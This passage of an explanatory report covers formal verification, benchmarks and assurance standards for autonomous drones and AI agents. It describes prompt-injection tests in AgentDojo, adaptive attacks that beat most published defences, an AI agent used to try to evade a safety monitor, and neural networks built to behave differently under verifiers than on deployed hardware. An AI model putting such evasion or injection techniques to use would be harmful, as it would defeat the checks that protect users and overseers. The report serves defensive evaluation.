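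The choice of aircraft may also make the results look better than they would elsewhere. The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because the technical and cultural barriers were lower than on other systems, so a less willing programme might need more time and money. The potential saving is still large, because testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months.

The Reaper may not benefit for long, because the Air Force decided to speed up its plans for a cheaper replacement after losing dozens of Reapers in the war with Iran (DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper after combat* (2026)). The tools and lessons could still apply to the new aircraft.

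DARPA's Accelerator funds smaller projects in which defence contractors work with the developers of formal-methods tools. Red teams also assess these projects before and after the work. According to DARPA (2025), the assessors need access to both the military software and the tools. The projects were due to start in December 2025 and last 18 months (DARPA), so the final assessments should come around the middle of 2027.

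A smaller trial took place in 2024 on an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, write that even if a red team hacked into the vehicle, the team could not make it do anything the operator had not approved. They also cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. They don't explain how DARPA made the estimate, and trials on a few vehicles can't establish a figure for the whole military.

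### Early evidence on cost and effort

*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), the Pentagon's progress report from May 2026, contains no red team results. Shull lists the Capstones as running until 2028 and gives defining the performance indicators as a next step. Officials should settle the indicators before the second round of attacks, because otherwise they could choose whichever measures happened to improve. Shull also reports that a 2025 assessment of one procurement found positive effects on cost, quality and schedule, but gives no figures.

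Shull's slides propose five levels of assurance, starting with an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. The second level describes the valid inputs at every interface, the third certifies memory safety, and the fourth proves stated properties. The fifth requires functional correctness and proofs of security against a defined threat. In the same month, DARPA's *RFI* (2026) asked for ideas on matching such levels to a mission's needs and costs. If different projects stop at different levels, their red team results could help show how much each level adds, which the HACMS results could not.

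More detailed evidence on effort comes from researchers at the defence company BAE Systems, who tried formal tools on electronic warfare software as part of DARPA's PROVERS programme. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* that the tools they combined produced more than 160,000 warnings, including 40,000 about library code. At one minute each, one person would need 67 working weeks to read them all. Many warnings flagged only possible errors, so someone would have to check the code by hand.

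The tools also disagreed. On a small file with several known bugs, including out-of-bounds access and a memory leak, the abstract interpreter IKOS gave 17 warnings but missed the leak. The model checker ESBMC gave one warning, and Facebook's tool Infer gave none. A team that relied on Infer alone might have concluded that the file was safe.

Tools that prove properties chosen by the programmer took more work to use. For a five-line loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to 9, the researchers had to write seven lines of annotations, some of them only so the tool could prove that the loop ends. BAE's engineers had already said they had little interest in learning new specification languages, so the researchers left interactive theorem provers, the kind of tool used for seL4's proofs, out of their survey.

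## Using benchmarks to compare tools and defences

Benchmarks allow verification tools or defences to be compared by giving each one the same problems. A red team's results help less with this comparison because they describe only one system. Some benchmarks measure how many properties a verification tool can prove or disprove, and others measure how well a defended system resists a set of attacks. A verification tool can score perfectly on a system that violates every property, because finding a counterexample counts as a correct result.

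### Scoring neural network verifiers

The main benchmark for neural network verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, ranging from image classifiers to aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. Whoever proposes a set also chooses its time limits, such as 116 seconds per problem for collision avoidance and 20 seconds for sentence classifiers. All the tools run on rented computers that cost the same.

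According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown result earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Speed earns no bonus. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set gets 100, making the highest possible total 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Total score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | No result |
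|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write Vibecheck in two months, and it beat tools that specialists had developed for years. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, tries a standard attack and then a standard bound. It settled 46% of the problems, so a large part of the competition no longer separates good verifiers from basic ones.

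A score of 100 on a benchmark set means only that no other tool did better. On 60 hard problems about classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN scored 100 with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, which left 22 unsettled.

Penalties can also outweigh the points a tool earns for correct answers. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems correctly but incurred 86 penalties, so its points came to 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 and its score for the set was zero. If those 86 results had been "unknown" instead, NeuralSAT would have narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place.

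### Reading the unknown results

Suppose the delivery company checks its perception network on 100 landing images, with one robustness property for each. The verifier proves 70 properties, finds counterexamples to 20 and runs out of time on the other 10.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many problems did the tool settle? | 90 of 100 |
| How many properties definitely hold? | 70 |
| How many definitely fail? | 20 |
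| How many could hold at most? | 80 |

The tool's score is 90%, but the network's is 70%. Leaving out the timeouts would give the network 70 ÷ 90, or 78%, which is accurate only if the unsettled properties hold about as often as the settled ones. There is no reason to expect this, because verifiers tend to run out of time on properties that are barely true or barely false, which is also where an attacker would look for weaknesses.

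The company should therefore count the 10 unknown properties as insecure until it has settled them, perhaps by running the verifier for longer or splitting each problem into smaller ones. It also has 20 confirmed failures to repair. If it does this by retraining the network, all 70 proofs will no longer apply, because they were about the old weights.

### When a verifier is wrong

A false proof is worse than a timeout because nobody knows to look further. The usual cause is a bug in the verifier or a rounding error that makes a bound slightly too tight. VNN-COMP's penalty is meant to deter such mistakes, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

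A tool can expect to gain points by guessing, even if a counterexample is certain to expose every wrong guess. If it declares a property proved with a probability p of being right, its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive whenever p exceeds 93.75%. One entrant, SobolBox, works roughly this way. It samples the network at many points, searches around the most extreme outputs, and declares the property true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still tied for first on two sets, credited with as many proofs as the tools that had actually proved properties. On a third set, it incurred two penalties and scored zero.

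The results on a set of 200 problems about vision transformers are more puzzling. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This may be a real advance, but there are reasons for doubt. ACT settled only 49 of 200 problems about more conventional image classifiers, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN. On another set, it incurred penalties on seven of the eight problems that had counterexamples. The proposers of the transformer set had removed the problems for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

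Planted counterexamples are a better test, because the organisers know about them even if no tool finds them. SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attack methods. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN incurred one. Another set encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks, so every answer is known. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple incurred 14 penalties.

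The penalty counts overstate the number of false proofs because they also include missing and invalid counterexamples. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties, at least partly because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

### Exact numbers and real processors

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the drone's processor rounds after every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds proved for the exact network may not hold for the deployed network.

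Suppose the last step of a network adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and the drone reports a person if the total is above 0.5. The exact total is 1. Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so adding from left to right gives 0 and the drone misses the person. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

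This is a security problem as well as a source of small errors, because someone who supplies a network can exploit it. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the hidden behaviour doesn't appear when the network is computed exactly. The researchers mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, as a possible solution. For the drone, engineers could also fix the order of operations and verify that version, although the proof would apply only to that software and processor.

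Rounding complicates the competition too. The organisers check a counterexample by running its input through a reference program. In earlier years they tolerated inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has had to be strictly within the permitted range, with no tolerance. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

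### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. There is no similar check for a verifier's result that none exists unless the tool also produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof steps that a separate program can verify.

For the two-neuron network that compares neighbouring pixels, a certificate could list the two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, each with a calculation showing that the output is at most 0.2. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't have to find the cases, so it can be much smaller than the verifier. If a bug made the verifier skip the second case, the checker would reject the certificate. A certificate for a large network might contain millions of cases, but checking each one would still be simple.

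The VNN-COMP organisers list mandatory certificates as a long-term goal. Competitions for ordinary software have begun to test this kind of evidence. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes a contest that evaluates validators, which are programs that check the "witnesses" verifiers produce to support their verdicts. The contest tested three verifiers and one validator on 254 tasks in the recently introduced SV-LIB format.

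Certificates would make it much safer to rely on a tool like Vibecheck, whose code came from an AI model. They wouldn't solve the rounding problem unless the statement they prove describes the processor's arithmetic.

### Controllers in motion

VNN-COMP mostly involves verifying neural networks on their own. ARCH-COMP, a competition for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion, has a category for neural controllers connected to a moving vehicle or machine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmark systems. In one, the car ahead brakes and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. In another, a quadcopter must climb to a target height and stay there. The organisers call the competition friendly and deliberately don't rank the tools.

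One of the tools, CORA, reported 14 proofs and seven violations in 23 tests and left two undecided. Finding a violation counts as a success for the tool, even though it means the controller failed. Five of the violations concern an aircraft system meant to prevent mid-air collisions.

A tick in the results table does not always mean that a tool verified the benchmark as specified. CORA's proof for balancing a pole on a cart covers starting ranges only 40% as wide as the benchmark specifies. With four variables, that is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting conditions. The tool immrax treats every controller as if it reacted continuously, but most of the benchmark controllers update at fixed intervals. A drone that corrects its course ten times a second can overshoot when a continuously corrected one would not.

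The results also show that training can greatly affect verification time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a standard controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's state. A company that intends to verify its controller should therefore plan for verification before training it.

The quadcopter is the most relevant benchmark for the delivery drone. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, despite its 12 state variables. But the model has no wind, no interference with the sensors, and a controller that always knows the quadcopter's true state. The proof is useful evidence that CORA can handle a drone's equations of motion, but it doesn't show that the drone would survive false satellite signals.

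CORA's developers tuned its settings for each benchmark, and the 12 systems were the same as the year before. A company using CORA on a new drone should expect worse results, at least until someone tunes the settings for that drone.

### Two scores for an agent

Benchmarks for AI agents usually test defences rather than proof tools. AgentDojo, released in 2024, puts an agent in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. The original version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal hidden in data the agent will read. Ordinary software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

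This gives separate scores for usefulness and security. Both are needed, because an agent that refuses every request resists all attacks. A model that is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions also looks secure, but may become less secure when the company upgrades it.

Researchers were still using AgentDojo in 2026, but its standard attacks now barely distinguish between the strongest defences. In the FORGE experiments, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either the origin rules or the information-flow rules, and Palumbo and colleagues consider the difference between the two no larger than the variation between repeated runs. However, the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks under the origin rules.

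Other benchmarks test agents that use a command line, which gives them many more ways to cause harm than a fixed set of office tools. Solko-Breslin and colleagues used two such benchmarks, InterCode-NL2Bash and ATBench, to measure how well their monitor limits the risk of leaking sensitive files.

### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are written in advance, so a defence can pass by blocking the patterns they share. A real attacker can study the defence and try something else. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute compared existing attacks with new ones developed by its red team, using AgentDojo and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

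In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported a broader test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

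Those defences relied on prompts, training or filters. A formally enforced policy should resist attacks better, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker writes. An attacker can still target the conditions the guarantee depends on, for example by finding an action that the monitor doesn't intercept. Tether's developers tested for this by having an AI agent try to evade the monitor, and they repaired the monitor until the agent failed. This is better evidence than blocking recorded attacks, but a different attacker might find an error that this agent missed.

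A guarantee can also depend on benchmark scores. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing a privacy detector on a representative set of documents and using the results to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. If the detector misses 2 of 200 private documents, the observed rate is 1% and the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3.1%. Their monitor uses this limit to bound the risk of a sequence of actions. But the limit applies only to documents like those in the test, so an attacker who can tailor documents to the detector could invalidate every bound calculated from the limit.

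### No whole drone, no real attacker

None of these benchmarks tests a complete robot against a realistic attacker. VNN-COMP includes perception networks and controllers, but no radio link or operating system. The neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP models motion without an attacker. AgentDojo does include attacks, but its agents act only in simulated software. A drone could do well on all three and still crash if a false sensor reading passed from one verified component to the next.

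VNN-COMP has begun to include a wider range of properties. Its new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that compare several runs of the same network, which the old one couldn't. Noninterference requires such comparisons, but so far the competition has used the feature for simpler requirements, such as whether an output always rises with a certain input. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties of this kind, and a fifth to 47 of them.

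A benchmark for the delivery drone could give every team the same simulated aircraft and the same attacker model. The attacker would control the streaming program, be able to send radio messages and have limited influence over one sensor. The benchmark would count completed deliveries separately from successful attacks, and report which properties of each component were proved, broken or unknown. The attackers would need to see each defence before choosing their attacks, and some test flights would have to stay secret so that nobody could tune a drone to them.

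Such a benchmark would take a lot of work to run, because people or capable AI agents would have to attack every entry afresh. VNN-COMP avoids this work by giving every tool the same fixed networks and properties. This is reasonable for comparing proof tools but much less so for comparing defences. Scores from different years would also be hard to compare, since the attackers would improve. VNN-COMP has the same problem, because its scores depend on that year's best tool and on which problem sets the entrants vote to include.

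## Presenting the evidence against standards

A delivery company that has formally verified, attacked and benchmarked its drone still has to convince an assessor, such as an aviation authority, a certification laboratory, an insurer or a customer. The assessor didn't build the drone and may have only a few weeks to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims.

### What an assessor needs

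The claim "the drone is secure" is too vague to assess. The company can make a better claim, "the drone executes only authorised commands", if it defines a command, says who may authorise it and attaches the attacker model.

The company also has to identify the exact system: the compiled program, the kernel version and configuration, the processor board and the settings the drone flies with. If two drones run identical software but only one has signing turned on, the claim is false for the other.

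The proof should come with everything needed to rerun it. The US National Academies point out that a third party can audit a formal proof automatically, without trusting the reasoning in it. Rerunning the proof doesn't show that the model matches the drone, so the assessor also needs a list of the proof's assumptions and evidence for each. If the company has no evidence for an assumption, it should say so, because an assessor can sometimes accept a known gap by restricting where the drone flies.

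The last item is a plan for changes, which says what the company will prove or test again when it updates the drone.

### A case for "only authorised commands"

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. For this claim, the company can divide the argument into five parts, all of which must hold.

| Part of the claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Evidence for the assumption |
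|---|---|---|---|
| Every operator command passes through the signature checker | Analysis of the architecture, and seL4's integrity theorem | The running configuration matches the model, and no device overwrites memory | Automatic comparison of the two, hardware settings, and a red team's attacks on the camera driver |
| The checker accepts a command only if its code is valid and its counter is new | Proof about the machine code | The drone remembers the counter without power | Tests that cut the power while the drone is saving the counter |
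| Each accepted command matches one that the ground station sent | Protocol proof of injective agreement | Only the ground station and the drone have the key | Key-loading procedure, audit records and a separate key for each drone |
| The sender may give that command | Proof of the authority rules | The list of permitted senders is correct | A signed record of every change to the list |
| The mission manager invents no operator commands | Proof that its code meets its contract | The contract defines "operator command" correctly | Review by engineers who didn't write it |

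The evidence is probably weakest for the secrecy of the key. An attacker who bribes the technician who loads the keys can command the drone even if all the proofs are correct.

Small doubts also add up. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the five parts and the doubts are independent, the confidence in the whole claim is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If at most one part can be wrong, it is 75%. An assessor might therefore reject a case in which every part looks fairly good. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody can measure confidence in a key-loading procedure that precisely.

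### How Resolute builds the argument

An assurance case written by hand can go out of date as soon as an engineer adds a connection to the design. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that the HACMS team built to prevent this. The tool generates the case from the AADL model of the architecture, so a change to the model changes the argument.

The engineer writes rules that state what would be enough to justify a claim. Two of the HACMS rules, simplified and adapted to the delivery drone, are:

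```
only_checked(x) <=
   for every connection c into x:
      is_sensor_data(c) or only_checked_link(c)

only_checked_link(c) <=
   unalterable(c) and
   (is_checker(source(c)) or only_checked(source(c)))
```

The first rule says that a component receives only checked commands if each of its incoming connections carries either sensor data or checked commands. The second says that a connection carries only checked commands if nobody can alter them on the way and they come from the signature checker, or from a component that itself receives only checked commands. The engineer then asks Resolute to prove the claim for the flight computer, and Resolute works backwards through the model:

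```
FAILS  flight computer receives only checked commands
  ok     link from motion sensors carries sensor data
  FAILS  link from mission manager carries only checked commands
    ok     nobody can alter the data on this link
    FAILS  mission manager receives only checked commands
      ok     link from signature checker
      FAILS  link from height filter
```

The argument fails because height requests from the perception software reach the mission manager through the filter without passing the signature checker. This path is intentional, so the engineer can add an exception for connections that carry only filtered heights, and the argument then succeeds. But an exception can easily hide a mistake, because Resolute will accept the label if someone marks the wrong connection as sensor data.

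If Resolute fails to prove a claim, the claim may still be true, because the rules list sufficient reasons and there may be others. A successful proof is only as reliable as the rules it uses. One example rule from Gacek and colleagues treats a program's memory as protected if the model names seL4 as its operating system. That rule would accept a kernel running on several processor cores, which none of seL4's proofs covers. A better rule would also check the configuration. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that Resolute can't determine whether a rule is valid, so experts still have to review the rules.

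The method worked reasonably well on a real design. The HACMS quadcopter's full model had seven times as many software components as the simplified one, yet few rules had to change. The main problem was loops in the flow of data, which would have made the backward search repeat endlessly. The team instead calculated every component that a message could reach before passing through decryption, then checked that the motor controller wasn't among them.

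Resolute can also call other tools and use their results, and it reruns the tools each time it builds the case. However, *ACCESS* (2024) notes that Resolute works only on the architecture, because applying it to the implementation would create too many states. The 2014 version also had no dedicated place to record assumptions, so the company would have to supply the last two columns of the drone's table separately.

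### What the standards ask for

A standard tells the company which evidence an assessor expects. Those most relevant to autonomous systems differ widely in how they treat formal proof.

| Standard | What it asks for | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | Evaluation of a product against stated security requirements, including attacks by the evaluators | Required for the security policy and design |
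| DO-326A (aircraft security) | A process for finding security risks to an aircraft and showing that its defences work | Not required, but usable as evidence |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | Evidence that the software meets its requirements, with more for more dangerous failures | Permitted by its supplement DO-333 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (road vehicles) | Threat analysis and security engineering throughout a vehicle's life | Not required, but usable as evidence |
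| IEC 62443 (industrial systems) | Secure development, and defences matched to a level of attacker | Not required, but usable as evidence |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | A safety case with independent assessment | Not required, but usable as evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (neural networks) | A method for assessing robustness | The subject of the standard |

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, comes closest to requiring proofs like seL4's. It has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). EAL5 is titled "semiformally designed and tested" and EAL6 "semiformally verified design and tested", though EAL6 also requires a formal model of the security policy. EAL7 adds formal descriptions of the product's functions and top-level design, with a proof that they correspond. Very few products reach EAL7. One is a data diode, a device that lets data through in only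 one direction, made by the Dutch company Fox-IT.

Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the running program. The chain of documents ends at the source code, and the standard leaves the relationship between that code and the installed software unclear. seL4's proofs go further. But the evaluators also examine how the company develops and delivers its product, which no theorem about a kernel covers.

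According to *Formal methods* (2025), a guidance note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the 2022 edition requires the formal model to cover all of the product's security functions. The previous edition let developers choose which policies to model. If the drone company submits its whole mission computer, it will have to model key storage and software updates as well as command authentication. It could avoid much of that work by submitting only the signature checker, but a buyer might then think the certificate covers the whole drone. Older national guidance, such as *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2022) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, addresses the previous editions. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a similar guide on developing and evaluating formal security models.

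For aircraft software, formal proof can replace some of the usual testing. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Formal verification for functional safety* describes DO-333 as an important extension of DO-178C and states that formal methods can make certification easier. To use proof in this way, the company must show that its method is sound and justify its assumptions. It must still run some tests on the real computer, which is sensible because a proof about the code may depend on a wrong model of the processor. Neither DO-178C nor DO-333 addresses whether an attacker can break the proof's assumptions. DO-326A does cover attackers, but it doesn't specify which theorems to prove.

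Carmakers have less reason to produce proofs, because ISO/SAE 21434 lets them choose their own methods. Krauß, Lauser and Zelle (2026) argue in *Wie ein mathematischer Beweis Schwachstellen identifiziert, die kein Test findet* ("How a mathematical proof identifies vulnerabilities that no test finds") that the car industry should adopt formal security analysis, which is already standard in cryptography. They name diagnostics, charging and wireless updates as interfaces an attacker could use.

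IEC 62443 grades defences by the attacker they should stop, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. These grades help a buyer state what they need, but they aren't precise enough for a proof, because a term like "extensive resources" leaves unclear whether the attacker can read a drone's memory.

UL 4600 is the most natural fit for an assurance case. It also calls for companies to monitor whether the case still holds once the product is in use. For example, the repaired braking rule assumes that false rangefinder readings are off by no more than five metres, so the drone company could count how often the rangefinder differs from another trusted sensor by more than that.

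The most relevant document for the perception network is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the second part of a series on neural network robustness. It gives a method for using formal tools, but the company still has to justify the set of images and the amount of change its proofs cover.

### What is binding

Most of these standards are voluntary until a law, regulator or contract requires them. For example, an aviation authority might accept DO-178C as one way of meeting its rules but let a company propose another. Whether the authority asks for such evidence depends on the drone's size and where it flies.

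The newer rules on AI and connected machines are at different stages.

| Rule or programme | Dates | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 | Binding on carmakers |
| EU AI Act, security duties for high-risk systems | August 2026 or August 2027 in the 2024 text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delays to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding from the date that applies |
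| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Binding on makers of machinery, including many robots |
| European guidance on machine learning in aviation | Concept paper in March 2024, proposed specifications in November 2025 | The concept paper is guidance |
| NIST's work on agent security | Request for information in January 2026, standards initiative in February 2026 | Voluntary for private companies |

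Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity and to show that each type of vehicle has suitable protection. ISO/SAE 21434 is a common way to organise the evidence, but following it doesn't replace approval under the regulation.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour, including through manipulated inputs and poisoned training data. It doesn't require formal proof. Its requirements apply to drones and cars mainly through separate aviation and vehicle rules, which the EU has to write with the Act in mind, so the article on cybersecurity doesn't apply directly to the delivery drone.

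Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. If a company follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed the original 2025 deadline for these standards, and following a draft doesn't create this presumption. Following the ISO/IEC standard on neural network robustness doesn't create it either, even though that standard covers a similar subject.

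The Machinery Regulation is more direct. Safety-related control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the manufacturer must protect important software against corruption. These requirements would apply to a warehouse robot that loads the company's drones, but not to the drones, because the regulation largely excludes aircraft. A proof that false network messages can't make the robot's arm move would be useful evidence, though an assessor could accept other evidence.

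Aviation standards for machine learning have developed slowly, partly because established methods trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a single weight in a neural network. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, which is separate from the aviation regulator's own guidance. It would be risky to assume that a robustness proof for the drone will satisfy a future rule. Azaiez and colleagues mention a possible gap between what formal verification establishes and what regulators expect.

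Guidance for the AI dispatcher is even less specific. NIST, the US standards agency, began its 2026 work by asking companies and researchers how attackers could exploit agents and how to stop them. Until there is an agreed standard, the company could present its agent's policy and monitor as an assurance case too, listing among its assumptions that the monitor sees every consequential action.

### Credit for tools that may be wrong

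An assessor who accepts a proof in place of a test also has to decide whether to trust the tool that produced it. In aviation, this is called tool qualification, and DO-178C and its companion DO-330 base the amount of evidence required on the harm that an error in the tool could cause.

Suppose a failure of the drone's flight software falls into the most serious category. A program that generates flight code then needs the highest qualification level, 1, because its mistakes can go straight into the drone. A verification tool needs level 4 if the company uses its results to skip other work, such as a separate review, and level 5, the least demanding, if it could only miss an error. This ranking makes sense for ordinary faults, but it may be too lenient for security, because an attacker who knows that a verifier overlooks a certain kind of overflow can search for one.

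A tool doesn't need qualification if something else checks its output. This is especially useful for proofs written by AI, because the company only has to justify trusting the proof checker and the software that translates the drone's program into a theorem, not the language model. If the translator leaves out an instruction, the checker will correctly approve a proof about a program that differs from the one on the drone.

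Neural network verifiers are harder to qualify because many produce no certificate, and some have reported false results in competitions. The company could run two verifiers and accept a property only if both prove it, but this helps less if they share a library or both ignore rounding. The drone's architecture avoids the problem for the claim about authorised commands by keeping the perception software out of that argument.

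### When the evidence expires

A proof about version 1.0 may not hold for version 1.1, but repeating all the verification after each update would be wasteful. The plan for changes should therefore identify what each piece of evidence depends on.

| Change | What needs checking again | What can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| The height filter's limit rises | The filter's code, and the contracts that depend on its limit | The signature checker's proof |
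| Engineers recompile the software with a new compiler | Proofs about machine code, and timing measurements | Proofs about unchanged source code |
| The perception network is retrained on new images | All of the network's robustness proofs and tests | The proof that height requests stay within limits |
| The drone moves to another processor board | Kernel configuration, device access and timing | Protocol proofs |
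| Researchers publish a new attack on the processor | Assumptions about hardware | Proofs, as statements about their models |

The last row is easy to miss because nobody has changed the drone, so a plan that reopens the case only when the software changes would leave the old assumption in place.

Some engineers may delay updates to avoid losing a certificate, which leaves known vulnerabilities in the drone for longer. Common Criteria reduces this problem by letting a certificate continue after minor changes, once the developer has analysed their effects, but major changes need another evaluation. According to Fiscal Solutions' *BSI Enables Faster Software Updates Without Recertification*, a BSI pilot planned from February 2026 instead certifies a manufacturer's development process, so that updated software keeps its certified status without a new assessment. This could get repairs to users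 sooner. But even with a certified process, a theorem proved about the old code may not hold for the new code, so the process for the drone's signature checker should include rerunning the proof before each release.

The effort of repairing proofs matters more when software is released often. Shull reports that more than 80 US defence programmes have adopted a policy that requires working software at least once a year. If a release changed 200 verified lines, and repairing the proof took as long per line as seL4's original proof did, one specialist would need about five and a half months. Monthly releases would therefore occupy five or six specialists full time. Anthropic's AI-written proofs for 123 libraries suggest that this work could be sharply reduced, though the libraries are simpler to verify than flight software.

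### Safety and security teams

Aircraft and car companies often have one team for safety and another for security, each with its own standards and documents. One team's solution can then create a problem for the other. For example, a safety team might want any nearby phone to be able to stop a drone's motors in an emergency. To the security team, this is an unauthenticated command that can drop the drone onto someone. Both teams could complete their checklists before anyone noticed the conflict.

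They also use probability differently. Suppose two position sensors each fail once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion, which a safety assessor may consider negligible. The calculation can be accurate for wear and tear but useless as evidence about an attack, for example if both sensors rely on satellite signals.

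A shared assurance case would show both teams that their claims depend on the sensors being independent. The safety team could support this assumption with failure records, and the security team could support it with an analysis of how one attacker might reach both sensors. If the security analysis doesn't support it, the company should reopen the safety claim too. The shared case should also cover the emergency stop. The company might limit the stop to a physical switch on the drone, or let phones request a controlled landing but not cut the motors.

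### Levels of resilience

Few companies will prove everything about a drone, so buyers need a way to ask for less than complete proof. DARPA (2026) sought ideas for graduated levels of resilience in its request for information DARPA-SN-26-71, open from 4 May to 12 June. The request is a consultation and does not bind manufacturers.

The five levels in Shull's slides show what such a scheme might look like, and each has a deliverable that a contract could require. The scheme would probably work best if applied to one component at a time. For the delivery drone, the company might supply an automatically extracted architecture for the whole system (level 1), a description of valid inputs for every interface (level 2), a memory-safety certificate for the radio driver (level 3), proofs of selected properties for the mission manager (level 4) and full functional correctness with a security proof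 for the signature checker (level 5). The video-streaming program might need only the first two levels, because the architecture prevents it from affecting flight.

Giving the whole drone a single level would be misleading. If the drone took the level of its strongest component, a level 5 signature checker could distract buyers from an unverified satellite receiver. If it took the level of its weakest component, the company would have little reason to prove anything about the checker while the streaming program remained unverified.

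The idea of matching rigour to need dates back at least to *Formal Methods for Safe and Secure Computers Systems*, a study of the field commissioned by BSI. In it, Garavel and Graf (2013) discussed gradual levels of rigour and designs that use formal methods only in part. Writing mainly for managers of safety-critical and security-critical projects, they found a growing number of successes but limited industrial use, in a field so fragmented that experts often disagreed and general rules had many exceptions. Cyberagentur, the German cybersecurity research agency, also says that formal verification of software has never reached widespread industrial use.

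Shull's explanations for the slow adoption include a shortage of experts, an exaggerated idea of the cost, and policies that give contractors no clear reason to use formal methods. Levels with definite deliverables could help with the policy problem, but they won't help much with the shortage of experts unless a buyer can check the deliverables without an expert. DARPA addressed the shortage among suppliers in its 2025 *Request for Information*, which asked whether a draft guide gave companies without formal-methods expertise enough information to write an implementation plan.

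A level also describes how rigorous the evidence is, not whether the company chose the right properties. A mission manager with proofs of ten properties could qualify for level 4 even if none of those properties rules out an authorised command opening the parachute during a climb. A contract for the drone should therefore specify each component's properties and attacker model as well as its level.
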